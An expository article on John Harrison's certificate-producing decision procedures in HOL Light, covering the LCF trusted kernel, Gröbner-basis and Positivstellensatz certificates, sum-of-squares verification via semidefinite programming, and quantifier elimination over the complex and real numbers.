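# John Harrison's certificate-producing decision procedures and sums-of-squares verification

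## The trusted kernel and the separation of finding from checking

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a user's mathematical proof against the rules of a formal logic. Much of the user's work goes into proving small arithmetic facts that mathematicians would not stop to justify. Most proof assistants therefore include decision procedures, which are programs that automatically settle any statement of a given kind, such as one about linear inequalities.

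John Harrison wrote the proof assistant HOL Light and used it at Intel to verify floating-point algorithms. His problem was that a prover that accepts only steps carried out by a small trusted core is reliable but slow, while fast arithmetic programs can give wrong answers.

Wrong answers from such programs are easy to find. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk had Maple, a commercial computer algebra system, evaluate the same integral in two ways. Maple's general formula gave about 0.412 at one value of its parameter, while direct numerical integration at that value gave about 1.974. They add that all the major algebra systems make similar errors. The stakes are higher in hardware. The floating-point bug in Intel's Pentium processor cost $475 million, and Harrison (2010) cites this loss in *Formal Theorem Proving and Sum-of-Squares Techniques* as a reason to use theorem provers.

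### The kernel

HOL Light follows a design that Robin Milner and his assistants developed in the 1970s for Edinburgh LCF, a prover for the Logic of Computable Functions. Harrison's *HOL Light* (2009) describes the system as one large program in the functional language OCaml, in which a theorem is a value of a protected data type called `thm`. OCaml's type checker ensures that ordinary code can create such a value only through the kernel, a small part of the program that contains ten rules of inference, three axioms and a facility for making definitions.

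The kernel's inference rules are small. `REFL` takes a term t and returns the theorem t = t. `ASSUME` takes a formula p and returns the theorem that p follows from p. `EQ_MP` takes a theorem that p and q are equivalent and a theorem p, and returns the theorem q.

Users soon stop calling the kernel's rules directly, because anyone can write an OCaml function, called a derived rule, that calls them in a useful order. An early example is `SYM`, which turns a theorem s = t into t = s. It first calls `REFL` to get s = s. It then calls `MK_COMB`, the rule that applies equal functions to equal arguments, twice to get (s = s) = (t = s). Since s = s is already a theorem, `EQ_MP` then gives t = s.

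Derived rules call other derived rules. One of the higher-level rules is `REAL_ARITH`, several dozen pages of code that prove facts of linear arithmetic over the real numbers. In one of Harrison's examples, it proves that if a ≤ x and b ≤ y, if |x − y| is smaller than both |x − a| and |x − b|, and if two further comparisons of distances hold, then a = b. The user types the statement and gets back the theorem, which the program derives through about 50,000 primitive inferences.

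A bug in those dozens of pages cannot produce a false theorem. The function will raise an exception or, at worst, return a true theorem other than the one the user requested, and a simple comparison in the code guards against that.

The kernel cannot check whether a theorem is stated as the user intended. An attempt to prove a false statement will at least fail. In *Complex quantifier elimination in HOL* (2001), Harrison describes testing his routines on identities from a number theory book. They failed to prove one because the printed version had a sixth power instead of an eighth and one of its sums lacked some terms. But the kernel will accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the user intended or that relies on a definition of the wrong notion, and only a human reader can catch that mistake.

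A fault in the kernel would be worse, since every theorem depends on it. The risk is small, but *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) reports that von Wright found a few errors and obscurities in the logical core of HOL, the older system from which HOL Light descends, when he formalised what counts as a proof in it. The kernel also depends on the compiler and the hardware. Harrison conceded in a 1995 email that this is true of every prover, but he claimed that LCF lets one give "a simple, coherent account of what the logic is". For further assurance, a user can have the system log each primitive step, as Wong had made HOL do by 1993, and check the log with a separate, simpler program.

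### Three ways to add a decision procedure

When a prover lacks a procedure that a user needs, the quickest solution is to run an outside program and trust its answer, which amounts to adding a rule to the kernel. The designers of PVS, another prover of the period, deliberately chose powerful built-in rules. Harrison does not call this disreputable, since someone looking for bugs may find them sooner with fast, unverified tools. But he worries that developers add one "obviously sound" extension after another, reasoning by induction that any number of them will do no harm, although experience shows that such extensions are often unsound.

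Reflection keeps the guarantee by proving the program correct inside the prover. The user writes the procedure as a function in the logic and proves, once, that whenever it accepts the coded form of a formula, that formula is provable. From then on, the prover runs the function and skips the detailed proof. The main working example in 1995 was NQTHM, the prover of Robert Boyer and J Moore. Its users could define a function that rewrites terms and prove that the rewriting preserves every term's value for all values of its variables. The system then installed compiled code for the function. Boyer and Moore did this for a simplifier that cancels terms in arithmetic equations, and the correctness proof took one of them a day.

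Harrison chose to write proof-producing procedures, such as `REAL_ARITH`. Such a procedure can be written in any style and is not itself verified, but it ends by deriving its answer through the kernel. Many in the field believed that this could never be fast enough for serious work. David Basin, for example, wanted procedures "not hampered by the need to produce a proof with primitive rules". Harrison looked for measurements to support such remarks and found none.

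Harrison began his defence by arguing that people using provers spend most of their time thinking of a proof, so a slower rewriting step hardly matters. He added that many slow procedures were just badly programmed. His more important point for later work was that sophisticated procedures spend most of their effort on search, which needs no inferences. A program may go through millions of clauses before it finds a refutation, but the refutation is usually short, and only the refutation has to pass through the kernel.

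Harrison also thought that advocates of reflection underestimated its difficulties. Efficient procedures rely on arrays and shared pointers, whereas the functions one reasons about in a logic are idealised. Boyer and Moore had to take special precautions because integers in their version of LISP silently wrapped round on overflow. Closing this gap properly would require verifying the real code against a formal semantics of its programming language, and he knew of no substantial case where anyone had done so. McLaughlin and Harrison, in *A Proof-Producing Decision Procedure for Real Arithmetic* (2005), add that a verified program leaves no proof for a third party to check. Proof-carrying code, where a program is distributed with evidence of its safety, requires such a proof.

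The case for reflection is strongest when an answer comes from a long computation and there is no short certificate to check. Harrison deliberately chose such a problem, binary decision diagrams, which are shared graphs that represent Boolean formulas and are much used in hardware verification. His version as a derived rule ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation. Plain arithmetic is also awkward, because an LCF-style prover must derive even the sum of two integers by inference, when the machine could add them directly. Harrison admitted that the constant factor there "may be enormous". For this reason, ProofPower, a relative of HOL, has addition of numerals as a primitive rule.

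Harrison judged a slowdown by a factor of 40 tolerable because a constant factor seldom separates the feasible from the infeasible. That seems right for a one-second task, but it is less reassuring for a procedure already near the limit of what computers can do. McLaughlin and Harrison's procedure for the real numbers, which has to prove each step, ran about a thousand times slower than its unchecked counterpart. The 1995 verdict also rested partly on how little anyone had yet used reflection in practice, which was bound to change. The argument from search has held up better. In 2001 Harrison called the ability to separate finding from checking "fundamentally important" for certain procedures, and often much more practical than reflection.

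### Certificates

What passes from the search to the kernel is a certificate: data, found by any means whatever, from which the kernel can check a proof at little cost. Linear inequalities give the simplest kind. Take the constraints 2x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2. No real numbers x and y satisfy them all, and the multipliers 1, 2, 1 are enough to prove it. Write each constraint as a quantity that has to be nonnegative, multiply, and add:

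(3 − 2x − y) + 2(x − 1) + (y − 2) = −1

If x and y met the constraints, the left-hand side would be a sum of nonnegative numbers. But it equals −1, so no such x and y exist.

Finding the multipliers requires a search, which one can do by hand here. Adding the first and third quantities removes y and leaves 1 − 2x, and adding twice the second then removes x. With hundreds of constraints, a program might run the simplex algorithm, the standard method of linear programming. The kernel only checks the multipliers, which takes one addition however they were found. Wrong multipliers are harmless because the check fails. For example, the multipliers 1, 1, 1 give −x where the proof needs −1.

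The same method also proves implications. To show that x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2 imply 2x + y > 3, a procedure assumes the negation of the conclusion, 2x + y ≤ 3, and refutes the three constraints together. Restricting the evidence to this one form loses nothing over the real numbers, because by Farkas's lemma suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite system of such inequalities has no solution.

Richard Boulton brought this kind of reasoning to HOL. In *On efficiency in theorem provers which fully expand proofs into primitive inferences*, Boulton (1992) made a procedure for linear arithmetic about ten times faster through straightforward programming changes, which supports Harrison's complaint about badly written code. Boulton (1994) reports in his thesis, *Efficiency in a fully-expansive theorem prover*, that the finished procedure allowed HOL users for the first time to prove many arithmetic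 lemmas automatically in a practical time, typically a second or two. Harrison later noticed that Boulton's procedure, which worked over the natural numbers, had separated search from proof by using such multipliers, in this case constants attached to linear expressions. If the multipliers are polynomials, the same scheme can refute systems of polynomial equations, using Gröbner bases for the search. Adding sums of squares extends it to nonlinear inequalities.

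Manuel Blum had been urging a similar approach for software in general. In *Program result checking*, Blum (1993) proposed checking a program's results and leaving the program itself unverified. Mori and Itoh, in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, informally define a checker as a program that may call the program it is checking and that, with high probability, reports "correct" when that program is correct and "incorrect" when it is not. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, proposed building such checkers into working software. McLaughlin and Harrison cite Blum for the observation that an easily checked certificate is more tractable than a proof of the program. Their standard is stricter than his, because a checker in Blum's sense may err with small probability and a kernel inference may not.

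If the search program does not need to be trusted, it can be separate from the prover. In *A Sceptic's Approach to Combining HOL and Maple*, Harrison and Théry (1998) connected HOL to Maple and had HOL check Maple's answers. Factoring a polynomial is hard, but HOL can check the factors by multiplying them together. Finding an antiderivative can take much ingenuity, but HOL can check it by differentiating. Harrison and Théry relate this to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly.

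Multiplying out the factors confirms a factorisation, but it doesn't show that a polynomial has no factors or that Maple has listed every solution of an equation. Someone has to devise a different certificate for such claims, and there may be no short one. The method has lasted for problems where checking an answer is easy. The *HOL Light Tutorial* by Harrison and Lee (2025), for example, has a chapter on linking the prover to Maxima, another algebra system, for factoring and integration.

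### Quantifiers

Whether a statement of arithmetic has a convenient certificate depends a good deal on its quantifiers, the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Quantifier elimination turns a formula with quantifiers into an equivalent one without them. Over the rational numbers, for example, "for all x, if x < a then x < b" is equivalent to a ≤ b. If the original formula has no free variables, such as a and b here, the result is a claim about particular numbers, like 2 < 3, which a computer can usually evaluate directly. A method that eliminates all quantifiers is then a decision procedure for the whole theory.

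The universal fragment is much narrower. It contains the statements whose quantifiers are all "for all" and come at the front, such as "for all x and y, if x > 0 and y > 0 then xy > 0". It excludes statements such as "for every x there exists a y with x < y". Many practical problems fall within the fragment, and it suits certificates well. A universal statement is false only if some system of equations and inequalities has a solution, so a certificate that the system has no solution proves the statement. With mixed quantifiers there is no single system to refute. McLaughlin and Harrison knew of no algorithm for the full theory of the real numbers that seemed to divide into a search and a quick check, so they had to carry out essentially every step of their own algorithm by inference.

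## Quantifier elimination over the complex and the real numbers

Harrison developed two procedures for the complex numbers. One handles any arrangement of quantifiers and proves every step, while the other handles only universal statements and checks a certificate. Both can prove some of the same theorems, which allows a direct comparison.

### Turning a quantifier into a division

Harrison's full procedure, published in 2001, depends on the fundamental theorem of algebra, by which every non-constant polynomial in one variable has a complex root. Harrison first proved this theorem in HOL Light. The theorem implies that every such polynomial splits into linear factors, one for each root.

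For two polynomials p and q, the statement "for all x, if p(x) = 0 then q(x) = 0" means that every root of p is a root of q. It holds exactly when p divides q raised to the degree of p. The power is needed because p may repeat a factor. For example, every root of (x − 1)² is a root of (x − 1)(x − 2), but (x − 1)² does not divide (x − 1)(x − 2), though it does divide its square. The degree of p is always a high enough power because no factor can occur in p more often than that.

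The one exception, easy to overlook on paper, is when p and q are both the zero polynomial. The statement is then true, but p counts as having degree 0, and zero does not divide q⁰ = 1. Harrison lists this case separately in his formal theorem.

Whether p divides a power of q depends only on their coefficients, so the test removes x from the formula. The rest of the procedure converts other formulas into a form the test can handle. It starts with the innermost quantifier, rewrites "for all" as "there is no counterexample", and splits the formula into cases. In each case it must decide whether some x satisfies a list of equations and inequations (statements that a polynomial is not zero). It merges the inequations into one by multiplying their polynomials, since two numbers are both nonzero exactly when their product is nonzero.

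It merges the equations by a form of division. Suppose the equations are yx² + 3z = 0 and zx³ + y²x + 7 = 0, and y is not zero. Multiplying the second by y and subtracting zx times the first gives

(y³ − 3z²)x + 7y = 0

which can replace the second equation. If y is zero, the first equation shrinks to 3z = 0, and the procedure has to treat that case separately. In the end at most one equation and one inequation remain. To say that some x has p(x) = 0 and q(x) ≠ 0 is to deny that every root of p is a root of q, so the divisibility test gives the answer.

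The example also shows why the method is slow. The degree in x fell from 3 to 1, but the degree in y rose from 2 to 3, and the procedure still has to eliminate y. On Harrison's 366 MHz laptop, the procedure took 4.6 seconds to prove that x² = 2 and y² = 3 imply (xy)² = 6. Proving the usual criterion for a quadratic to have two distinct roots, a statement with five quantifiers, took hours. When Harrison left the coefficients a, b and c free, the procedure eliminated the other two quantifiers in 25.8 seconds, but recognising the usual criterion in the result took manual work.

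Harrison needed one of the theorems while verifying a series for π, where he had to show that x² + √2x + 1 has no real root. He replaced √2 with a, and the procedure proved in 10.5 seconds that a² = 2 and x² + ax + 1 = 0 together imply x⁴ + 1 = 0. Since x⁴ + 1 has no real root, neither does the original polynomial.

### Logging a Gröbner basis computation

A single identity proves the same theorem:

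x⁴ + 1 = (x² + ax + 1)(x² − ax + 1) + (a² − 2)x²

The premises make both terms on the right-hand side zero, and anyone can confirm the identity by expanding the products. Harrison's second procedure searches for certificates of this kind.

It starts by negating the theorem. The negation claims that some a and x satisfy a² − 2 = 0, x² + ax + 1 = 0 and x⁴ + 1 ≠ 0. A number is nonzero exactly when some multiple of it equals −1, so the procedure can replace the last condition by the equation (x⁴ + 1)z + 1 = 0, where z is a new variable. It now has three polynomials p₁, p₂ and p₃, which are supposed to be zero together, and it looks for multipliers q₁, q₂ and q₃ such that

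q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ = 1

Such multipliers refute the negation, because the left-hand side would be 0 wherever all three polynomials are 0. In this example, the multipliers −x²z, −(x² − ax + 1)z and 1 work.

The search uses Buchberger's algorithm, which computes a Gröbner basis: a set of polynomials, computed from the given equations, that settles which polynomials are combinations of them. The algorithm treats each equation as a rule for replacing its leading term. Here a² becomes 2, and x² becomes −ax − 1. Applied to x⁴ + 1, the rules give

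x⁴ + 1 → −ax³ − x² + 1 → a²x² + 2ax + 2 → 2x² + 2ax + 2 → 0

Each replacement subtracts a multiple of one of the given polynomials, and the program records the multiplier. For x² + ax + 1 the multipliers are x², −ax, −1 and 2, which add up to x² − ax + 1. For a² − 2 the only multiplier is x². These two totals are the multipliers in the identity above.

In harder problems, two rules may turn the same term into different results. The algorithm then adds the difference as a new polynomial, with its own log, and repeats this until no new differences appear. It always terminates. If it produces a nonzero constant, the log for that constant provides the certificate.

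Because the kernel checks only the final identity, Harrison did not have to formalize Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, which implies that the algorithm will always find a nonzero constant if the equations have no common complex solution. He would have needed a formal proof of this only to prove statements false, since proving them true requires only the fact that multiples of zero cannot add up to 1.

Harrison compared the two procedures on one theorem, which states that if x and y are different roots of at² + bt + c, then a(x + y) + b = 0. The full procedure took 203.2 seconds and the Gröbner procedure took 1.8 seconds. He added that on larger examples the full procedure often ran out of time or memory where the Gröbner procedure was quick.

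These results changed Harrison's mind about whether Buchberger's algorithm could benefit from separating finding and checking, on which he had earlier made what he called "negative remarks". In 2001 he wrote that it should always be possible to get fairly compact certificates by simplifying the multipliers, but his program did not yet simplify them, and they could be large. The program took 13.71 seconds to prove that the three medians of a triangle meet at a point, and it spent most of that time on the proof in HOL.

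The theorem about medians concerns real coordinates, but a universal statement that holds for all complex numbers also holds for the real ones. Wu Wen-tsün had observed that surprisingly many theorems of geometry remain true with complex coordinates. Some theorems, however, hold only for real coordinates. For example, three distinct points on a circle in the real plane determine its centre. With complex coordinates, the points (2, 2i), (3, 3i) and (4, 4i) all lie at distance zero from both (0, 0) and (1, i), so both are centres. The Gröbner procedure cannot prove a theorem that is false over the complex numbers.

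The method is still in use. *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (2026) describes an interface between the proof assistant Lean and external algebra systems, with tactics that certify Gröbner bases and show that one polynomial is a combination of others. For statements with mixed quantifiers, the alternative to Harrison's full procedure is one that has itself been proved correct. In *A formal quantifier elimination for algebraically closed fields*, Cohen and Mahboubi used the proof assistant Coq to prove that quantifier elimination works for the complex numbers and every other number system in which all non-constant polynomials have roots.

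### Sign matrices for the real numbers

The divisibility test fails over the real numbers because some polynomials have no real roots. In *Real quantifier elimination*, Harrison gives the example "for all x, if x² + 1 = 0 then x + 2 = 0". The statement is true because no real x satisfies the premise, but x² + 1 does not divide any power of x + 2. A procedure for the real numbers must also handle inequalities.

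Alfred Tarski discovered the first quantifier elimination procedure for the real numbers in 1930. Harrison's *A HOL decision procedure for elementary real algebra* (1993) described an early proof-producing version. Harrison's first implementation was so slow, according to McLaughlin and Harrison, that it never eliminated two nested quantifiers. For their 2005 procedure, they chose a simpler algorithm that Lars Hörmander had published, based on a manuscript by Paul Cohen.

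The Cohen–Hörmander algorithm computes a sign matrix, a table that shows where each polynomial in a formula is positive, negative or zero. The polynomials x² − 3x + 2 and 2x − 3 have this one:

| Where | x² − 3x + 2 | 2x − 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| left of x₁ | + | − |
| at x₁ | 0 | − |
| between x₁ and x₂ | − | − |
| at x₂ | − | 0 |
| between x₂ and x₃ | − | + |
| at x₃ | 0 | + |
| right of x₃ | + | + |

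The points x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 3/2 and 2, but the algorithm records only their order. That is enough to decide whether some x satisfies given conditions on the signs of the two polynomials. For example, the fifth row shows that the first polynomial can be negative while the second is positive. No row has two zeros, so the polynomials have no common root.

To build the matrix, the algorithm takes a polynomial p of the highest degree and replaces it with its derivative and the remainders from dividing p by that derivative and by each of the other polynomials. All the replacements have lower degree, so repeating this step eventually leaves only constants, whose signs are known. The algorithm then works backwards, recovering the signs of p from the smaller matrix.

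In the example, p is x² − 3x + 2. Its derivative, 2x − 3, is also the other polynomial in the list, and dividing p by it leaves the remainder −1/4. At x₂, where 2x − 3 is zero, p equals this remainder, so it is negative. Far to the left, p has the opposite sign to its derivative, so it is positive. Therefore p has a root to the left of x₂. It has only one there, because the derivative would have to be zero between two roots, and it is never zero in that region. The same reasoning gives one root to the right of x₂, which completes the table.

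With several variables, the algorithm treats all but one as parameters. A leading coefficient may then be a polynomial in the parameters, and if the algorithm needs its sign, it has to consider each possible one. The number of polynomials also grows, since each step replaces one polynomial with its derivative and a set of remainders.

### Proving every step

McLaughlin and Harrison began with an ordinary program for this algorithm and rebuilt it so that each stage produced a theorem. They saw no way to verify only the result, because the justification for each entry of a sign matrix lies in the smaller matrices from which the program derived it. A checker given only the final matrix would have to reconstruct all that reasoning.

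While it builds a matrix, the ordinary program can leave a wrong sign in place and correct it at the next step, but a theorem cannot contain a false statement, even temporarily. McLaughlin and Harrison therefore added a sign called "unknown", defined as p(x) = p(x), which is true of every polynomial.

They saved some work by proving general lemmas about all polynomials, which the procedure could apply to particular ones in a single step. Even so, the proof-producing version took about 4,000 lines, plus another 4,000 to prove its lemmas, compared with about 600 for the ordinary program. The worst case was the code that adds temporary points at infinity to the two ends of a matrix, which grew from 3 lines to 90 and relied on lemmas that took another 3,000.

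Because of the thousandfold slowdown, even trivial problems took noticeable time. On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, the procedure took 1.5 seconds to prove that some x satisfies x − 1 > 0, and 600 seconds to prove that a certain polynomial of degree five has a root. It took 27 seconds to find a condition on a, b and c for ax² + bx + c to have a real root, and the condition was correct but filled half a page. When McLaughlin and Harrison supplied the familiar criterion, with its special cases for a = 0, the procedure took 9,940 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours, to prove it for all a, b and c. One direction of this criterion is a universal statement with a short sum-of-squares certificate.

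McLaughlin and Harrison described their work both as an inefficient implementation of an algorithm that applied in theory to hard problems but was not yet useful for them, and as a tool for proving the small facts that take up a user's time. While preparing the procedure, one of them had spent many hours proving such facts by hand, for example that xy is positive exactly when x and y are both positive or both negative.

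The second view seems fair for the problems they tested. On harder problems the algorithm would fail even if it did not have to produce proofs, so a faster kernel would not help. Harrison called it "completely hopeless" in practice to use such methods to find the conditions on p, q and r under which x⁴ + px² + qx + r is never negative.

### Later attempts to divide the work

For statements about a single variable, others have since separated search from checking. The proof assistant Isabelle has a procedure that uses Mathematica, an untrusted algebra system, to find the real roots of all the polynomials in a universal formula. Mathematica returns each root as a polynomial and an interval. For example, √2 is the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2. Isabelle then uses Sturm's theorem, a method of counting real roots, to confirm that the list is complete. It evaluates the formula at each root and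 at one point in each gap, which is enough because no polynomial changes sign between neighbouring roots.

Proving an existential formula takes even less evidence, since one suitable number is enough. McLaughlin and Harrison's procedure ran for 600 seconds on the degree-five polynomial x⁵ − 15x⁴ + 85x³ − 225x² + 274x − 120, but substituting x = 1 immediately shows that it has a root.

On the harder universal problems, Isabelle took longer to check the roots than Mathematica took to find them. The check also requires much more mathematics than multiplying out an identity, and it relies on reflection for speed.

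McLaughlin and Harrison's remark was about the full theory, where it has held up better. A single number cannot prove that for every x there is a suitable y, because y may have to change with x. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition, the leading general method, divides space into cells on which no polynomial changes sign and picks a sample point in each. Testing the formula at these points is straightforward. The hard part is proving that the signs stay constant within each cell, which the list of cells does not show. The developers of the Isabelle procedure wrote that they could not yet see how to divide the work between search and checking when there are several variables.

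Most work on the full theory has therefore gone into verifying complete algorithms. Cohen and Mahboubi (2012) verified one in Coq in *Formal proofs in real algebraic geometry*. Kosaian, Tan and Platzer (2023) later verified one in about 8,500 lines in *A First Complete Algorithm for Real Quantifier Elimination in Isabelle/HOL*, proving that the program's output is always quantifier-free and equivalent to its input.

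One of their examples is the statement that for some y, every x satisfies xy² > 0 or x² + y² > 0. To remove x, the program considers the cases y² > 0, y² = 0 and y² < 0 and works out which signs the two polynomials can take in each. One of them is positive for every x only in the first case, so the program returns "for some y, y² > 0". It does not detect that the third case is impossible, and such wasted cases multiply quickly.

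This program needs no new proof for each question, but Kosaian and colleagues found that it appeared to hang on all but the simplest one-variable examples unless they first applied a faster method for polynomials of low degree. Producing proofs was therefore only part of the problem in 2005. Kosaian and colleagues point out that the running times of both Tarski's algorithm and the Cohen–Hörmander algorithm can outgrow any fixed tower of powers of two.

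Cylindrical algebraic decomposition scales better but is much harder to verify, and in 2023 they knew of complete verifications only for the one-variable case. That has changed, as a library by Cohen, Djalal and Vermande now contains a formal proof of the method. *Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition in Coq/Rocq* (Vermande, 2026) presents work on the method in Coq, now renamed Rocq. However, a correctness proof does not make a program fast, and unverified systems owe much of their speed to decades of tuning.

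Work in Lean is less advanced. Khovanov (2025), in *Real Closed Fields Project*, described Tarski's result as "quite far away" and was unsure how well Lean could handle the computation. Lean's *Quantifier elimination for the theory of real closed fields* presents a verified procedure as a challenge problem and identifies the Cohen–Hörmander algorithm as needing comparatively little formalisation.

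## Proving inequalities by sums of squares

The polynomial 23x² + 6xy + 3y² − 20x + 5 is never negative for real x and y, and one line proves it:

23x² + 6xy + 3y² − 20x + 5 = 5(2x − 1)² + 3(x + y)²

Anyone can confirm the identity by expanding the right-hand side, which is never negative because it is a sum of squares (SOS), a sum of squared polynomials with nonnegative weights. *Verifying nonlinear real formulas via sums of squares* (Harrison, 2007) describes a HOL Light program that finds such sums with a numerical optimiser and then proves the inequality through the kernel.

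Harrison took the mathematics from others. In his 2005 talk *SOS and SDP for the universal theory of reals*, he called his role "ambassadorial" and said that "nothing of substance" in the talk was original to him. He credited Pablo Parrilo, who pioneered the search method, and older work by Shor. *Sum of Squares (SOS) Techniques* (Ahmadi, 2013) also lists independent papers by Lasserre and Nesterov.

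Checking a sum of squares stays easy when finding one is hard. One of Harrison's examples has four variables, degree six and fourteen terms:

w⁶ + 2z²w³ + x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ + 2x²w + 2x²z + 3x² + w² + 2zw + z² + 2z + 2w + 1

It equals (y²)² + (x² + w + z + 1)² + x² + (w³ + z²)². A reader can check this by expanding the squares by hand, but few would have guessed it.

### From a polynomial to a matrix

Parrilo's method turns the search for squares into a search for a matrix. Harrison (2007), in *Sums of Squares for Real-Closed Fields*, demonstrated it on

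p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴

Every term of p has degree 4, so the squared polynomials can contain only the monomials x², y² and xy. Put these in a list z = (x², y², xy) and look for a symmetric matrix Q with p = zᵀQz, which is called a Gram matrix of p. Expanding zᵀQz gives

q₁₁x⁴ + 2q₁₃x³y + (2q₁₂ + q₃₃)x²y² + 2q₂₃xy³ + q₂₂y⁴

Comparing this with p gives q₁₁ = 2, q₁₃ = 1, q₂₃ = 0 and q₂₂ = 5. The other two entries only have to satisfy 2q₁₂ + q₃₃ = −1, because x²y² is both the product of x² and y² and the square of xy. With λ = q₁₂, the rows of Q are (2, λ, 1), (λ, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −1 − 2λ).

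Every value of λ gives the same polynomial p, but only values that make Q positive semidefinite prove that p is nonnegative. Positive semidefinite means that zᵀQz is never negative, even if the three entries of z are arbitrary numbers. In that case, completing the square turns zᵀQz into a sum of squares. Conversely, any sum of squares for p gives a positive semidefinite Gram matrix.

The determinant of Q is (λ + 3)(2λ² − 5λ − 5), and Q is positive semidefinite for λ from −3 to about −0.766. Any rational λ in that range gives a certificate. For example, λ = −3 gives p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)².

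Larger polynomials leave many matrix entries free. The four-variable example above has 35 monomials of degree three or less, so its matrix is 35 × 35 unless the program can first rule out some monomials. Finding values that make such a matrix positive semidefinite is a standard problem called semidefinite programming (SDP), which is numerical optimisation over positive semidefinite matrices subject to linear constraints. SDP generalises linear programming, and interior-point algorithms solve it in polynomial time.

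### From decimals to a theorem

An SDP solver returns floating-point approximations, but the kernel needs an exact identity. The program's source code, in Debian's *sos.ml*, shows how Harrison gets an exact identity from these approximations. The example below applies the code's rules to p by hand.

The program writes the constraints to a file and calls CSDP, an existing SDP solver, to find the positive semidefinite matrix with the smallest trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). Here the trace is 6 − 2λ, so minimizing it means finding the largest λ allowed, which CSDP returns as roughly −0.766. The exact value is (5 − √65)/4, which is irrational, so the solver's decimal may lie slightly outside the permitted range.

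The program then tries rounding to the nearest whole number, the nearest half, the nearest third and so on up to denominator 31, and then uses powers of two from 2⁵ to 2⁶⁶ as denominators. Here the first attempt gives λ = −1, which is well inside the range. Rounding to thirds would have given −2/3, which is outside it.

The program rounds only the free entries and computes the others from them exactly, so the rounded matrix is always an exact Gram matrix of p. The rounding can fail only if this matrix is no longer positive semidefinite.

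Completing the square tests for this. With λ = −1 the rows are (2, −1, 1), (−1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The program takes the first diagonal entry, 2, and splits off a square that accounts for the whole first row, 2(x² − y²/2 + xy/2)². This leaves a smaller matrix for y² and xy, with rows (9/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2), and the program repeats the step. A negative diagonal entry at any stage would show that the matrix was not positive semidefinite, and the program would move to the next denominator. Here all three entries are positive, and the result is

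p = 2(x² − y²/2 + xy/2)² + (9/2)(y² + xy/9)² + (4/9)x²y²

None of the work so far has used the kernel. The program now proves by inference that the two sides are equal, expanding both into a standard form. It finishes the proof using the facts that squares are nonnegative and that sums and products of nonnegative numbers are too. Neither CSDP nor the rounding code appears in the proof.

The check is faster than quantifier elimination but can still be slow. According to a comment in the source code, one example works "but normalization takes minutes". Normalisation here means expanding polynomials by inference.

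### Inequalities with hypotheses

In practice, most inequalities hold only under certain conditions. As with linear inequalities, the program assumes that the conclusion is false and tries to refute the resulting system. The system may contain equations pᵢ = 0, inequalities qⱼ ≥ 0 and inequations rₖ ≠ 0. The program treats a strict inequality r > 0 as r ≥ 0 together with r ≠ 0.

The Positivstellensatz states that such a system has no real solution exactly when there are polynomials P, Q and R with

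P + Q + R² = 0

Here P is a sum of multiples of the pᵢ. Q is a sum of terms, each a product of the qⱼ multiplied by a sum of squares, and R is a product of powers of the rₖ. The products in Q and R may be empty, in which case they equal 1. At a solution of the system, P would be zero, Q would be at least zero and R² would be positive, so P + Q + R² could not be zero. As with the Nullstellensatz, the kernel needs only this easy half of the theorem.

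Harrison's example is the familiar fact that if ax² + bx + c has a real root, then b² − 4ac ≥ 0. The certificate is

b² − 4ac = (2ax + b)² − 4a(ax² + bx + c)

At a root the last term is zero, so b² − 4ac equals a square. To put this in the form of the theorem, let r = 4ac − b², which is positive if the conclusion is false. Moving everything to one side and multiplying by r gives

−4ar(ax² + bx + c) + r(2ax + b)² + r² = 0

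The three terms are P, Q and R². This is the universal half of the criterion that took McLaughlin and Harrison's procedure hours. The other half is the claim that a root exists, so it has no certificate of this kind.

The program searches for certificates up to a degree limit. Within that limit, it multiplies each equation by an unknown polynomial and each product of inequalities by an unknown sum of squares with its own Gram matrix. The condition that everything adds up to zero is linear in the unknowns, so a single call to CSDP can search for all of them. If the search fails, the program raises the limit by one and tries again. It also takes shortcuts. In the quadratic example, it would first use the equation to replace c by −ax² − bx, which leaves only (2ax + b)² ≥ 0 to prove.

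The test examples in Debian's copy of the code include the theorem that every point of a unit square is less than one unit from some corner. Others concern whole numbers, which the program handles by replacing a < b with a + 1 ≤ b and then treating the variables as real. One of these concerns integer division. If b is not zero and bc < (a + 1)d, then the quotient of c by d is at most the quotient of a by b. Harrison called this example "particularly gratifying" because his earlier manual proof was "hideous". He later added that it no longer worked as well as it had, and asked "what changed?" Numerical searches can be fragile in this way, but a proof remains valid once found.

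### Nonnegative polynomials that are not sums of squares

A nonnegative polynomial in one variable is always a sum of squares, and so is a nonnegative quadratic in any number of variables. In general this is not true. The standard counterexample is Motzkin's polynomial:

M = 1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y²

The polynomial M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative, because the average of 1, x⁴y² and x²y⁴ is at least their geometric mean, x²y². But M is not a sum of squares. If it were, a theorem of Reznik, which Harrison's program uses to discard useless monomials, would allow only 1, xy, x²y and xy² in the squared polynomials. The only product of two of these that equals x²y² is xy times itself, so the coefficient of x²y² would be a sum of squares of real numbers with nonnegative weights and could not be −3.

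Emil Artin proved that every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares of rational functions, which are quotients of polynomials. This solved Hilbert's seventeenth problem. For Motzkin's polynomial, Harrison gives four such squares. They all have the denominator x² + y², and their numerators are

x²y(x² + y² − 2), xy²(x² + y² − 2), xy(x² + y² − 2) and x² − y²

Harrison adds that no good algorithm is known for finding such decompositions in general and that the known bounds on them are "spectacularly bad".

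A well-chosen multiplier can bring the problem back to ordinary squares. For M, the factor 1 + x² + y² is enough:

(1 + x² + y²)M = (x²y − y)² + (xy² − x)² + (x²y² − 1)² + ¼(x³y − xy³)² + ¾(x³y + xy³ − 2xy)²

Since the factor is always positive, M is never negative. Harrison's test examples include a three-variable version of this product. The Positivstellensatz allows such multipliers, so Motzkin's polynomial lacks only the simplest form of certificate.

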